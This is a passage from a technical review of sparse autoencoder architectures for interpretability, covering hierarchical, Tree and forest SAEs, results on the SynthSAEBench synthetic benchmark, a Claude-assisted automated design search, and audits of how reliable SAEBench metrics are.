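where f_g is the list of latent values in group g and v_g is the group's weight. This penalty tends to set whole groups to zero together. If the "animal" group is zero, so is everything below it, and a child can be active only when its parent is.

For a tree with "animal" above "dog" and weights of 1, the groups are {animal, dog} and {dog}. We can compare the penalties for a dog, p + c, using Euclidean length for each group:

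| Atoms used | Ordinary L1 penalty | Tree penalty |
|---|---|---|
| p and c, with c below p | 2.00 | √2 + 1 = 2.41 |
| Merged atom below p | 1.41 | √2 + √2 = 2.83 |
| Merged atom in a tree of its own | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The tree penalty increases the penalty for merging if the merged atom stays below "animal". But if the merged atom can leave the tree, merging again gives the lowest penalty. A tree therefore protects a parent only from latents inside that tree. SAEs that build on this idea have the same limitation.

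### A small SAE for each general latent

Muchane and colleagues wanted an architecture that matches the parent-plus-refinement geometry found by Park and colleagues. Their hierarchical SAE has a TopK SAE of general latents and attaches a small SAE to each one. The reconstruction is

â = Σ_(j active) [f_j w_j + U_j SAE_j(V_j a)]

The first part in the brackets is the usual contribution of general latent j. For the second, the matrix V_j reduces the activation to 4 or 8 numbers, the small SAE selects one of its 16 or 64 specific latents, and U_j converts the result back to the full space. The small SAE runs only when its general latent is among the 32 active ones.

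The training loss adds three terms to the squared error:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + 0.1‖a − â_top‖² + 0.1 L_orth + 0.001 L_sparse

Here â_top is the reconstruction from the general latents alone. Its loss term works like a Matryoshka prefix with a low weight, so it should cause little hedging. If 20% of animals are dogs and the weight is 0.1, the earlier formula gives about 0.02 of "dog" in the "animal" atom. L_orth is the overlap penalty described earlier, and L_sparse is an L1 penalty.

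Each small SAE runs only when its general latent fires, so a specific latent never fires without its general one. The atoms can still have the wrong directions, though. A "dog" atom could contain part of the "animal" direction while the "animal" latent fires at a lower value, and the full reconstruction would be the same. The loss term for the reconstruction from the general latents alone discourages this.

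The tree adds little computation. With 2,304-dimensional inputs and 16,384 general latents, each with a small SAE that has 16 latents and works in 4 dimensions, the dictionary has 262,144 specific latents. Encoding the general latents takes about 38 million multiplications per input, and running the 32 active small SAEs adds about 0.6 million, or 1.6%.

Muchane and colleagues trained the hierarchical SAE on 1 billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, collected from Wikipedia articles in many languages. With 64 specific latents per general one, it reconstructed activations about as well as a standard SAE that took four times the compute. It also showed less first-letter absorption, which rose more slowly as the SAE got wider.

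They also checked for duplicate latents in different languages by translating 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and comparing the eight strongest latents on the last token. English and French shared an average of 3.8 of the eight, compared with 3.1 for the standard SAE, and French and Spanish shared 5.1, compared with 4.4. The improvement is consistent but modest, and it's only indirect evidence about hierarchy, because general latents are likely to match more often across languages anyway.

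The learned trees group related concepts, but the specific concepts aren't always kinds of the general one. For example, a general latent for marriage has specific latents for engagement, weddings and divorce, and one for the San Francisco Bay Area has a specific latent for Stanford. These groupings may still be useful to someone exploring a model. Muchane and colleagues tested the SAE only on Gemma's activations and token vectors, so we don't know whether it would recover a true hierarchy.

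### Firing together is not enough

To find parents and children in an ordinary SAE, researchers usually look for pairs in which the child almost never fires without the parent. Cao and colleagues call this activation coverage and define it as

coverage = (inputs where both fire) / (inputs where the child fires)

A true parent has a coverage of 1, but an unrelated latent can also have a coverage of 1. In one SAE, a latent with no clear meaning fired on 20% of tokens, and many specific latents never fired without it. In another, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" had perfect coverage of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it also fired weakly on those words.

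They therefore add a second requirement, the reconstruction condition. It says that both atoms should help to reconstruct the child's concept:

S = min(d* · w_child, d* · w_parent)

Here d* is the direction of the child's concept, estimated with a linear probe that detects when the child's latent fires. In the two-feature case, a dog's activation points along (p + c)/√2. Its cosine with each of p and c is 0.71, so the correct pair scores 0.71. An unrelated parent with a perpendicular atom would score 0.

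This condition filters out the political latent, but it depends heavily on the probe. The direction that best separates dogs from other animals is c alone. A probe that learned this direction would have a cosine of 0 with the "animal" atom, so the correct pair would fail. The condition is therefore a reasonable check on meaning, but a low score doesn't prove that two latents are unrelated.

Cao and colleagues built the two requirements into their Tree SAE. It arranges the latents in layers and gives each latent one parent in an earlier layer, or attaches it to an imaginary root that is always active. A latent with a parent can fire only when the parent fires:

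f*_i = f_i if f*_parent > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here f_i is the value that the encoder computes and f*_i is the final value. The loss is the sum of the squared errors after each layer:

loss = Σ_l ‖a − (â_1 + … + â_l)‖² + auxiliary terms

where â_l is what layer l adds. This works like the Matryoshka loss, but a Tree SAE also specifies which later latents depend on each general one.

The tree changes during training. A child whose parent rarely fires is rarely trained, so the method periodically moves inactive children to parents with more reconstruction error. If two parents have accumulated errors of 90 and 30 and there are four children to place, the first gets three and the second gets one, which makes the error 30 per child. In a test with four layers, this method brought the share of dead latents close to zero, compared with 8% in one layer without it. The rule uses only error and inactivity,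 so it can put a latent under a parent with an unrelated meaning.

Cao and colleagues also analyze why the loss should align a parent with its child's concept. For one parent and one child with perpendicular atoms, the layered loss is roughly

2 − 2S_p² − S_c²

where S_p and S_c are the cosines of the parent's and child's atoms with the child's concept. The lowest value occurs at S_p = 1 and S_c = 0, when the parent represents the child's concept completely and the child adds nothing. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this outcome. A parent with several different children can't match all of them, which probably prevents it in practice, but the analysis covers only one child.

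On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and feature splitting, and they reconstructed better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they weren't copies of one another. Tree SAEs also had substantially more parent-child pairs that met both conditions. In this test, a pair met the reconstruction condition only if the parent's and the child's atoms were both among the five most similar to the probe.

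The result on pairs is weaker evidence than the others, because the architecture enforces coverage and the researchers designed the loss to favor the reconstruction condition. They report that some pairs in the tree still violate that condition, and that Tree SAEs have more dead latents than other types of SAE. They didn't test whether the method finds the right parents in cases where those parents are known.

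### A forest across several SAEs

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, treat feature splitting as useful information about a hierarchy. They train four SAEs together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, and each must reconstruct the activation by itself. Every 5,000 steps, they assign each latent in a wider SAE to a parent, which is the latent in the next narrower SAE with the most similar encoder direction. The 20% with the lowest similarity get no parent. The result is a set of separate trees.

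The training objective adds a penalty for each parent and its children:

loss = Σ_levels (squared error + sparsity penalty) + 0.01 Σ_parents ‖o_parent − Σ o_child‖²

Here o is a latent's value multiplied by its atom, which is what the latent adds to its SAE's reconstruction. The method also replaces a randomly chosen 5% of the parents' outputs with the sum of their children's outputs during training. (The paper's formula keeps 5% and replaces the rest, but its description suggests that this is a mistake.)

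The forest's hierarchy differs from that of the other two tree designs. In a Tree SAE, the outputs of "animal" and "dog" add up to a dog. In the forest, "animal" and "dog" are in different SAEs and each describes the dog separately, so the "dog" atom must contain the full vector, p + c. The penalty then pulls the two outputs together. If the parent's output is p, the difference is c, which has a squared length of 1, and the parent can reduce this by taking in some of c. A high penalty weight would therefore encourage something like hedging. The small weight of 0.01 limits this effect, and Luo and colleagues found that much larger weights reduced explained variance.

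Since no gate forces children to be silent without their parents, firing is a real test of the forest. Luo and colleagues compared it with trees built afterwards from SAEs that they had trained separately. The mismatch score is the Hamming distance between a parent's firing pattern and the pattern in which it fires whenever any of its children does:

| Model and layer | P(parent fires given child), separate SAEs | P(parent fires given child), forest | Mismatch, separate SAEs | Mismatch, forest |
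|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.651 | 0.752 | 34.6 | 23.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 0.662 | 0.769 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.729 | 0.800 | 30.6 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.309 | 0.347 | 46.4 | 28.7 |

Joint training clearly helped, but in a strict hierarchy the probability that the parent fires when a child does would be 1. In Gemma, the parent didn't fire in about a fifth to a quarter of the cases where a child did, and in Qwen it didn't fire in about two thirds. Luo and colleagues say they can't tell whether the remaining mismatches come from their method or from activations that aren't hierarchical.

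Most of the improvement came from the penalty. Without it, the mismatch in layer 13 of Gemma was 29.7, compared with about 22.2 without the random replacement. The forest also had less first-letter absorption, with a score of 0.078 at 16,384 latents, compared with 0.156 for a separately trained SAE. Their explained variance was almost the same, at 0.710 and 0.712.

A language model judged whether 5,000 of the pairs consisted of a general concept and a more specific one, and accepted more pairs from the forest than from the separate SAEs. One tree divides time into daily and longer periods, then divides the daily branch into words such as "today", the word "day", and parts of the day. Luo and colleagues tested the method only on language models, so its trees, like those of the other two designs, have not been compared with known parents.

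### What a tree leaves out

A tree allows each feature only one parent, but many concepts have several. "French poetry" belongs under both "French" and "poetry". If it goes under "French", the tree doesn't link it to "poetry", and the SAE may need another poetry latent under every other language. Ten languages and ten kinds of writing need only 20 latents as separate features, but a tree with the languages at the top and a copy of each kind of writing under each language needs 110.

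General latents can still combine freely in the hierarchical SAE. On a token from the name of Peyo, the cartoonist who created the Smurfs, it used a latent for words that sound like "pay", a specific latent under it for "Pey", and a separate latent for comic books. However, each small SAE can activate only one specific latent, which suits mutually exclusive children such as breeds of dog. It can't represent a puppy that is also a corgi if "puppy" and "corgi" are both children of "dog".

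A tree can also turn an ordinary correlation into a strict hierarchy. In the earlier example, three in four umbrella texts also mention rain. If a Tree SAE places "umbrella" under "rain", the "umbrella" latent can't fire on the other quarter. Even if it is otherwise perfect, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.86. Training could avoid this loss by making the "rain" latent fire weakly on every umbrella text, but then "rain" would fire on texts that don't mention rain. The gate could thus create a false pair like the time latent and the political latent. Cao and colleagues suggest a softer gate, mainly to reduce the number of dead latents, and it might also help here.

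A method can also leave some latents out of the tree. When Luo and colleagues gave every latent a parent, the mismatch rose from 21.3 to 24.0, though some of that difference may come from leaving out the worst-matching pairs. Their method leaves out a fixed 20%, whatever the data contain, while about a third of the features in SynthSAEBench belong to no tree. The hierarchical SAE instead gives every general latent the same number of specific ones, whether or not it has any natural subtypes.

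In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) drew requirements for a good hierarchy from research on taxonomies and applied them to current SAE methods trained on visual data. The learned features generally offered a basis for sensible hierarchies, but the methods still had trouble producing good ones. Absorption was a major cause, both when a general latent was completely inactive and when it was active but too weak. A gate that checks only whether the parent's value is above zero prevents the first failure within a tree, but not the second.

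## What current architectures recover in large synthetic tests

Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs both separated parent features from their children in tests with a tree of 20 features. Their results differed greatly on SynthSAEBench, a much harder test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions.

### Five architectures on the standard model

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs on the benchmark's standard model. They trained each SAE, with 4,096 latents, on 200 million samples. They used L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds at each value. L0 can't be set directly in L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, so they adjusted the sparsity penalty during training to reach the target L0. For most architectures, the results hardly varied between seeds.

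| Architecture | Explained variance | F1 and MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Poor | Best: F1 up to about 0.88, MCC up to about 0.78 |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | In between, and close to each other | In between, and close to each other |
| Matching pursuit | Best | Poor |

The SAE that reconstructed the activations best therefore did not recover the features best. Even the Matryoshka SAE was far from perfect, since a cosine of 0.78 corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees between an atom and its feature.

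Much of this variation would not show up in a typical benchmark. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the same model, with MCCs ranging from 0.56 to 0.79, and tested them on a synthetic version of sparse probing. When the classifier could use 16 latents to detect one of the 4,096 most frequent features, almost every SAE scored above 0.99.

The Matryoshka SAE's lead may be partly due to its settings. Its prefixes had 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the synthetic model has 128 trees, whose roots are its 128 most frequent features. The smallest prefix therefore had exactly one latent per root, whereas nobody knows which prefix sizes would suit a language model.

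At an L0 of 15, the Matryoshka SAE did worse because many of its latents almost never fired. The usual remedy is to train these inactive latents to reconstruct the full SAE's error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead trained the inactive latents in each prefix on that prefix's error, which is larger. This reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Matching pursuit SAEs had no inactive latents at any setting.

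To see how well a detector could do with labels, the researchers also trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes averaged 0.980 precision, 0.968 recall and 0.974 F1. So the activations contain enough information to detect these features with a single weighted sum, and the SAEs did not extract all of it. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because the researchers chose each probe's threshold to maximize its F1, while an SAE latent counts as firing at any value above zero.

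### Why precision falls as recall rises

Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision in these SAEs. Counting explains part of this tradeoff. About 25 of the 4,096 most frequent features are active on a typical sample. If each latent detects one of these features and only 15 latents can fire, the SAE finds at most 15 of the 25, so recall is at most 60%. If 45 latents fire, at most 25 can be right, so precision is at most 56%. The benchmark averages over latents instead of firings, so its scores may differ from these figures, but the same tradeoff applies.

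Superposition makes it difficult for the SAE to get every firing right, even at an L0 of 25, where this is possible in principle. When a feature is active, it contributes about 4.5 to the activation's projection onto its true direction. The other active features overlap slightly with that direction and together add noise of about 0.9, by a rough calculation. With a cutoff halfway, at about 2.3, noise alone would make the latent fire on about 0.7% of samples. The average feature in this group fires on only 0.6% of samples, so about half of the latent's firings would be false. A higher cutoff would reduce false firings but miss more of the weak true ones.

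An encoder can reduce the noise by tilting its reading direction away from the features that interfere most. The probes presumably do this, and their scores show how much it can help.

### How matching pursuit fits noise

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso examined matching pursuit SAEs' poor recovery of features by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 without changing the number of features. This raised the average overlap between a feature and its closest neighbor from about 0.11 to about 0.26. All the SAEs had an L0 of 25.

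As the overlap increased, explained variance fell for every architecture except the matching pursuit SAE. That SAE got better at reconstruction (its explained variance rose) but learned the features less well (its MCC and F1 fell).

A calculation with random atoms shows how this can happen. Among 4,096 random atoms in 1,536 dimensions, the best match for an activation has a cosine of about 0.09, so subtracting it removes about 1% of the squared length. In 256 dimensions, the best match has a cosine of about 0.23 and removes about 5%. Matching pursuit repeats this search on whatever remains, which a one-pass encoder can't do, so it can reduce the error substantially with atoms unrelated to the true features.

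Merged atoms could also lower the method's scores, but they don't explain why reconstruction improves as the space gets smaller. The researchers' explanation, that the encoder exploits chance overlaps, fits that result better. They suggest this may also be why the simple encoder has been so hard to outperform, even though a more powerful one could in theory find better codes.

### Changing the synthetic model

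The other experiments changed one property of the synthetic data at a time:

| Property | Values tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation scale | 0 to 0.25 | Explained variance rose for all but Matryoshka SAEs. F1 fell slightly, and MCC showed no clear pattern |
| Correlation rank | 1 to 100 | Almost no effect |
| Hierarchy depth | 6 levels below the root with 2 children per parent, instead of 3 levels with 4 children | Same ranking, with L1 SAEs poor on every score |
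| Spread of feature strengths | Standard deviation from 0.5 to 10 | A large spread raised MCC but lowered F1 and explained variance |
| Firing rates | Reduced for all features, with L0 reduced to match | Broadly the same ranking |

Across the synthetic variants, Matryoshka SAEs generally recovered features best, and matching pursuit SAEs generally reconstructed inputs best. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one choice of settings, although the same kind of generator produced all the variants.

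Random correlation had only a small effect. Explained variance rose and F1 fell slightly, as we would expect if the SAEs mixed correlated features to lower their error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think hierarchy, an extreme form of correlation, and superposition noise probably overshadowed the effect of the weaker random correlations. Matryoshka SAEs were an exception, which they attribute to inactive latents.

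The range of correlations was also narrower than the settings suggest. The shared part of each feature's random number can't have more variance than the number itself. When any feature gets too close to this limit, the generator shrinks the weights of all features. By a rough calculation, this starts at a scale of about 0.12, so every setting from there to 0.25 should produce about the same correlations. The typical correlation between two features would then be at most about 0.08. If two features each fire on 5% of samples, a positive correlation of that size raises the chance that one fires when the other does from 5% to only about 7%. A few pairs have much stronger correlations, but the experiment mostly shows that weak correlation does little harm, and it doesn't test a model with many strongly correlated pairs like "rain" and "umbrella".

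The experiment on rank has a similar limit. The generator's formula implies that the typical correlation grows with the square root of the rank, from about 0.006 at rank 1 to about 0.06 at rank 100. Both values are so low that we wouldn't expect a visible difference. The researchers also expected little effect, but their reason was that they held the correlation scale at 0.075 and thought rank would change only the pattern of correlations.

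The deeper hierarchy put 16,256 of the 16,384 features into trees, compared with 10,880 in the standard model. But none of the experiments removed the hierarchy altogether, so we can't tell from them how much of the SAEs' error comes from hierarchy and how much from superposition or from having too few latents.

The results for feature strengths again show that errors in directions and errors in firings can occur separately. An SAE can learn a feature's direction from samples where the feature is very strong and stands out from the noise, but the same feature can be too weak to detect on other samples. The plain L1 SAE had the best MCC when strengths varied widely, which the researchers couldn't explain.

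Part of the fall in F1 may come from the data. The generator draws feature strengths with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 10, so about a third of the draws are negative, and it sets these to zero. The benchmark's definition seems to count such a feature as firing even though it adds nothing to the activation. If so, no detector could find those firings.

### Failure without hierarchy

Korznikov and colleagues found much worse recovery with their 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, even though the SAEs had a latent for each feature. When all features fired equally often, the TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them, but JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs failed as badly as BatchTopK. The researchers suggest that TopK succeeded because its fixed limit on active latents in each sample allows fewer alternative codes.

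The next test used features with very different firing rates, from about 1 sample in 300,000 to 1 in 16, with about 20 active on average. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. Recovering exactly the most frequent 8% would cover about 55% of all firings, and recovering the most frequent 43% would cover nearly 99%. TopK scored 43%, so most of the features it missed hardly ever appeared. The other three architectures missed many that appeared often.

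The features were independent, so hierarchy and correlation can't explain any of these failures. Plascencia's L1 SAEs also failed when none of the feature pairs were nested. Showing that hierarchy caused a low score on hierarchical data therefore requires a comparison in which only the hierarchy changes, as in the four-feature experiment on absorption.

The experiment by Korznikov and colleagues doesn't set an upper limit on what SAEs can recover in a language model with thousands of dimensions. They argue that more realistic data, with correlations, would only make recovery harder, which would be true if nothing else changed. But the feature directions in their data were unusually crowded. By a rough calculation, the average feature had a cosine of about 0.36 with its closest neighbor, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. A language model could have more dependence between features than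 their data but less interference.

In separate tests on SynthSAEBench, TopK did best, with an average cosine of 0.825 at k = 100, and Matryoshka did worst. This is almost the reverse of the ranking in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's original benchmark, where Matryoshka did best, though they didn't include TopK.

The two teams probably used SAEs of different widths. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, each latent would have to represent four features on average. A latent whose direction is midway between four perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.5 with each, so the average over all features couldn't be much above 0.5. A score of 0.825 therefore requires far more latents, presumably one per feature as in the team's other experiment. Matryoshka's advantage may depend on having a narrow SAE, on its prefix sizes or on the improved training of inactive latents. Korznikov and colleagues also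 don't report how much these scores vary between runs, so the reversed ranking needs replication.

TopK's large lead over BatchTopK is also surprising, since the two differ only in how they divide the active latents among samples. On Gemma-2-2B, a TopK SAE showed no comparable advantage over versions of itself with parts fixed at random values. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that TopK succeeded on their independent features because the data was simplified, but it also did best on SynthSAEBench.

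The SynthSAEBench results have been taken as further evidence that good reconstruction can hide poor recovery. Explained variance was indeed a poor measure of how much each SAE recovered, since BatchTopK with k = 20 explained 80% of the variance with an average cosine of only 0.32. But at that k, the four architectures ranked in the same order on both scores, so the SAE with the highest explained variance also recovered the most. This was not true in the comparison that included matching pursuit.

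### An automated search for a better SAE

An SAE trains on SynthSAEBench in about 20 minutes, so researchers can try many designs quickly. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes an automated search run by one of the benchmark's creators. He had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model, repeatedly propose a change, write the code, run the experiment and report the result. He occasionally edited its list of ideas.

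The best F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, about the same as the supervised probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. The final design was a Matryoshka SAE with five changes:

| Change | Effect | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| Lower k gradually during training | Training starts with more active latents than it ends with | An option in the researcher's code |
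| Block some of the losses between prefixes | Early latents no longer learn from the losses of intermediate prefixes, but still learn from the full SAE's loss | An option in the code, which the researcher had hinted at |
| Correct the encoder's first result | The encoder uses its reconstruction error to revise which latents fire | Claude, from a 2010 paper on sparse coding |
| Give more weight to samples with a high loss | A very small improvement | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts |
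| Sort latents by firing frequency | Frequent latents move into the small prefixes automatically | The researcher |

The gradual reduction in k agrees with the earlier finding that training is safer when L0 starts too high than when it starts too low.

The new encoder makes one correction. Let h be the encoder's values before selection and f the values after it. The encoder computes

h_new = h + 0.3 W_enc(a − b_dec − W_dec f)

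and then selects the active latents again. Suppose the activation is 4p, where p is the "animal" direction, and an unrelated atom u has a cosine of 0.2 with p. If the encoder reads along the atoms and there are no offsets, the two values are 4 and 0.8. When both latents fire, the reconstruction is too large by 0.8u. The correction lowers the false value from 0.80 to 0.56 but lowers the "animal" value only to 3.95. The false latent is then less likely to be selected.

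According to the post, using more than three corrections, or letting training adjust more of the encoder, increased explained variance but made the features worse. This resembles the overfitting of matching pursuit. However, when the post's sample code makes more than one correction, it subtracts each new reconstruction from the previous error instead of from the activation, so it removes the same content twice. If the experiments used this code, their results don't measure how the standard algorithm performs with more steps.

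A commenter on the post reported an even higher F1 of 0.989 from a separate search with Claude agents. This method leaves training unchanged and removes doubtful latents afterwards. For each active latent, it computes

score_i = w_i · (a − â) + f_i

for atoms of length 1. This is the inner product of the atom with the error that would remain if its latent were silent. In the example above, the false latent scores −0.8 + 0.8 = 0 and the "animal" latent scores 3.84, so a small cutoff removes only the false one. The commenter said that the method removed about a third of the active latents.

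This method's reported F1 of 0.989 is higher than the probes' 0.974. A higher score is plausible because each probe reads one feature with a single weighted sum, while this method also uses the other latents to account for interference. But the 0.989 figure comes from a forum comment, and the commenter hadn't tested the method on a language model.

The main concern is that both searches tried many ideas on one synthetic model and reported scores from that same model. Another commenter warned that such searches can select changes that scored well by luck. Scores on this benchmark vary so little between seeds that luck is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.88 to 0.97, though it could explain some of the smallest gains. A more likely explanation is that the changes suit this particular model. The researcher suspected this too, and planned to test the design on synthetic models with different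 properties.

His first tests on language models were inconclusive. The encoder correction seemed to fail at the strength of 0.3 that worked on synthetic data, and at lower strengths any benefit was too small to distinguish from noise. He thought sorting latents by frequency was almost certainly an improvement but hadn't proved it. Testing one change properly could cost more than $1,000 in computing. The gains on SynthSAEBench are good evidence that better encoders are possible when features are linear, but very weak evidence about whether this design is useful for language models.

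### Is the SAE the bottleneck?

No SAE architecture perfectly recovers the features in SynthSAEBench, even though all of them are directions. SAEs may do badly on language models because the models don't represent every concept as a direction, but that can't explain the imperfect recovery here. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the assumption of linear features.

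The results support part of this conclusion, since they show that current SAEs can fail even when every feature is linear. They don't rule out nonlinear features in language models, so an SAE trained on a language model could fail both because some features are nonlinear and because it recovers the linear ones poorly.

The benchmark also gives the SAE only a quarter as many latents as there are features. That leads to hedging, so some of the error might come from the width the researchers chose. They reply that SAEs for language models are also always too narrow, and that the problem to solve is recovering features cleanly despite this.

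To measure the effect of width, the researcher who ran the automated search gave a decoder with 4,096 atoms the true feature strengths, as if it had a perfect encoder, and trained only the atoms. The decoder reached an MCC of about 0.87. The best ordinary SAE had an MCC of 0.78, so more than half of its shortfall from 1 would remain even if its latents fired perfectly. The improved SAE's MCC of 0.84 is close to the 0.87 limit.

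The perfect SAE of width 4,096 has an MCC of 1, so the width itself doesn't rule out a score above 0.87. Squared error favors hedging, so researchers would probably need a different reconstruction loss, not just a better encoder, to exceed that score.

The automated search raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 without adding latents, so narrow width wasn't what limited how accurately the original SAEs' latents fired. The researcher had expected hedging to prevent such accurate firing. The claim about the bottleneck is therefore strongest for the encoder. For the atoms, the limit comes from combining a narrow SAE with a squared-error loss.

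Experiments on SAEs with a latent for every feature could further separate these causes. If Korznikov and colleagues used such SAEs on SynthSAEBench, their best score of 0.825 would mean that extra width alone doesn't solve the problem, though they tried only two values of k. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also includes SAEs with 16,384 latents for the 16,384 features. It switches off the rule that makes a child's strength follow its parent's, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from the standard model.

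## Whether the synthetic findings hold in language models

MCC and F1 can be computed only when the true features are known. They aren't known for language models, so any evidence that a synthetic finding carries over is indirect. A failure seen in synthetic data might also appear in a language model and respond to the same changes, as first-letter absorption does when width or L0 changes. The same architectures might perform best in both settings, or a formula derived for synthetic data might predict a measurement on an SAE trained on a language model. Comparing architectures and testing predictions both require reliable scores for SAEs trained on language models, and recent work gives reasons to doubt that researchers can produce them.

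### Do the architecture rankings agree?

SAEBench, the suite that Karvonen and colleagues built, scores SAEs on eight metrics. They found that gains on the older proxy metrics did not reliably bring better practical performance. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, did slightly worse on the older metrics despite their lead at separating concepts. The original SynthSAEBench comparison had a similar pattern, but the agreement is not complete:

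| Comparison | Synthetic data | Language models | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka and BatchTopK | Matryoshka recovers features better but reconstructs worse | Matryoshka has less absorption and slightly worse reconstruction | Yes, in the original benchmark |
| Matching pursuit and other types | Best reconstruction, poor recovery | Best reconstruction, but more absorption than TopK on GPT-2 small | Yes |
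| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Close on every score | Close on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160 | Yes |
| TopK and BatchTopK | TopK recovers far more features | No sign of a comparable lead | No |

The most informative agreement is that matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed well but learned poor features in both synthetic data and language models. The Matryoshka result is less secure, because Matryoshka SAEs ranked last when Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on SynthSAEBench. Their rank on synthetic data therefore depends on the setup.

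### How far SAEBench can be trusted

Chanin audited six SAEBench tests, including targeted probe perturbation (TPP), spurious correlation removal (SCR) and RAVEL. TPP removes the latents most important for one class, such as a profession, and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work. SCR is the misleading-cue test that gave the perfect SAE too low a score. RAVEL tests whether one fact about an entity, such as the country a city is in, can be changed without changing other facts about it.

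To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times with different random seeds on the same SAE from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which had about 65,000 latents. The third column below gives the smallest gap between two single runs that would be reliable at the 95% level. The last column compares each test's ranking of 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench-16k with the true MCC ranking.

| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable gap | Rank correlation with true MCC |
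|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| Larger probing suite, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 | Not tested separately |
| Written descriptions of latents | 0.839 | 0.016 | Needs real text |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | Needs a language model |
| SCR, removing 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| TPP, removing 10 latents | 0.025 | About 0.04 | −0.03 |

TPP fails, since its noise threshold is larger than its average score and its ranking of SAEs is unrelated to the true one. SCR's correlation with MCC falls to −0.64 when the test removes 500 latents, so better SAEs tend to score worse, although SCR looks acceptable in the table. During training, SCR scores also fell for both of the BatchTopK SAEs that Chanin followed, even at the standard setting of 10 latents, and TPP scores fell for every SAE when the test removed 50 or more latents. An SAE should not get worse as it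 trains, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

The remaining tests can distinguish very different SAEs but often can't distinguish similar ones. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE with different numbers of nested levels, using three training seeds for each. Only seven of 34 metrics showed a difference between the versions that was unlikely to be due to chance. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the other three were RAVEL's main score and two scores from the larger probing suite, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. On nine metrics, a different version scored best for each training seed.

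The metrics also ranked the SAEs differently. Their average rank correlation was 0.44 when the SAEs were very different and 0.08 when the SAEs were similar.

The audit affects some of the earlier evidence for particular designs. The gap in absorption between Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs is probably too large to be noise, although the audit did not cover the absorption metric. The evidence for giving smaller weights to the inner prefixes is weaker, since one of the tests that favored it was TPP. SAEBench also includes SCR and TPP among its tests of how well an SAE separates concepts, so some of Matryoshka's reported advantage may rest on unreliable scores.

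The audit's check against true features is itself circular because it relies on SynthSAEBench. A test that tracks MCC there could fail on a language model whose features are arranged differently. This doesn't affect the noise and the falling scores, because Chanin measured those on Gemma.

### SAEs with random parts

If a high score shows that an SAE has learned real features, an SAE that is prevented from learning them should score much lower. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with three restricted versions of ordinary SAEs:

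- In the frozen decoder version, the atoms stay at their random starting directions and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder version, the encoder directions stay random, while the thresholds and atoms learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder version, the atoms can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions.

They trained these on 500 million tokens, with 73,728 latents for two layers of Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for one layer of Llama-3-8B. The following scores are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

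| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Written descriptions of the latents also scored almost as well for the soft-frozen SAE as for the fully trained one (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones, and that current tests therefore can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

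The second half of this conclusion is better supported than the first. The paper's headline comparison uses the best restricted version for each test, but no single version did well on all of them. The frozen decoder came close on probing with one latent but was far behind on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across all layers and versions, the fully trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and was significantly better on probing with one latent in 21 of 30 and on RAVEL in 20 of 30. With only three seeds, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

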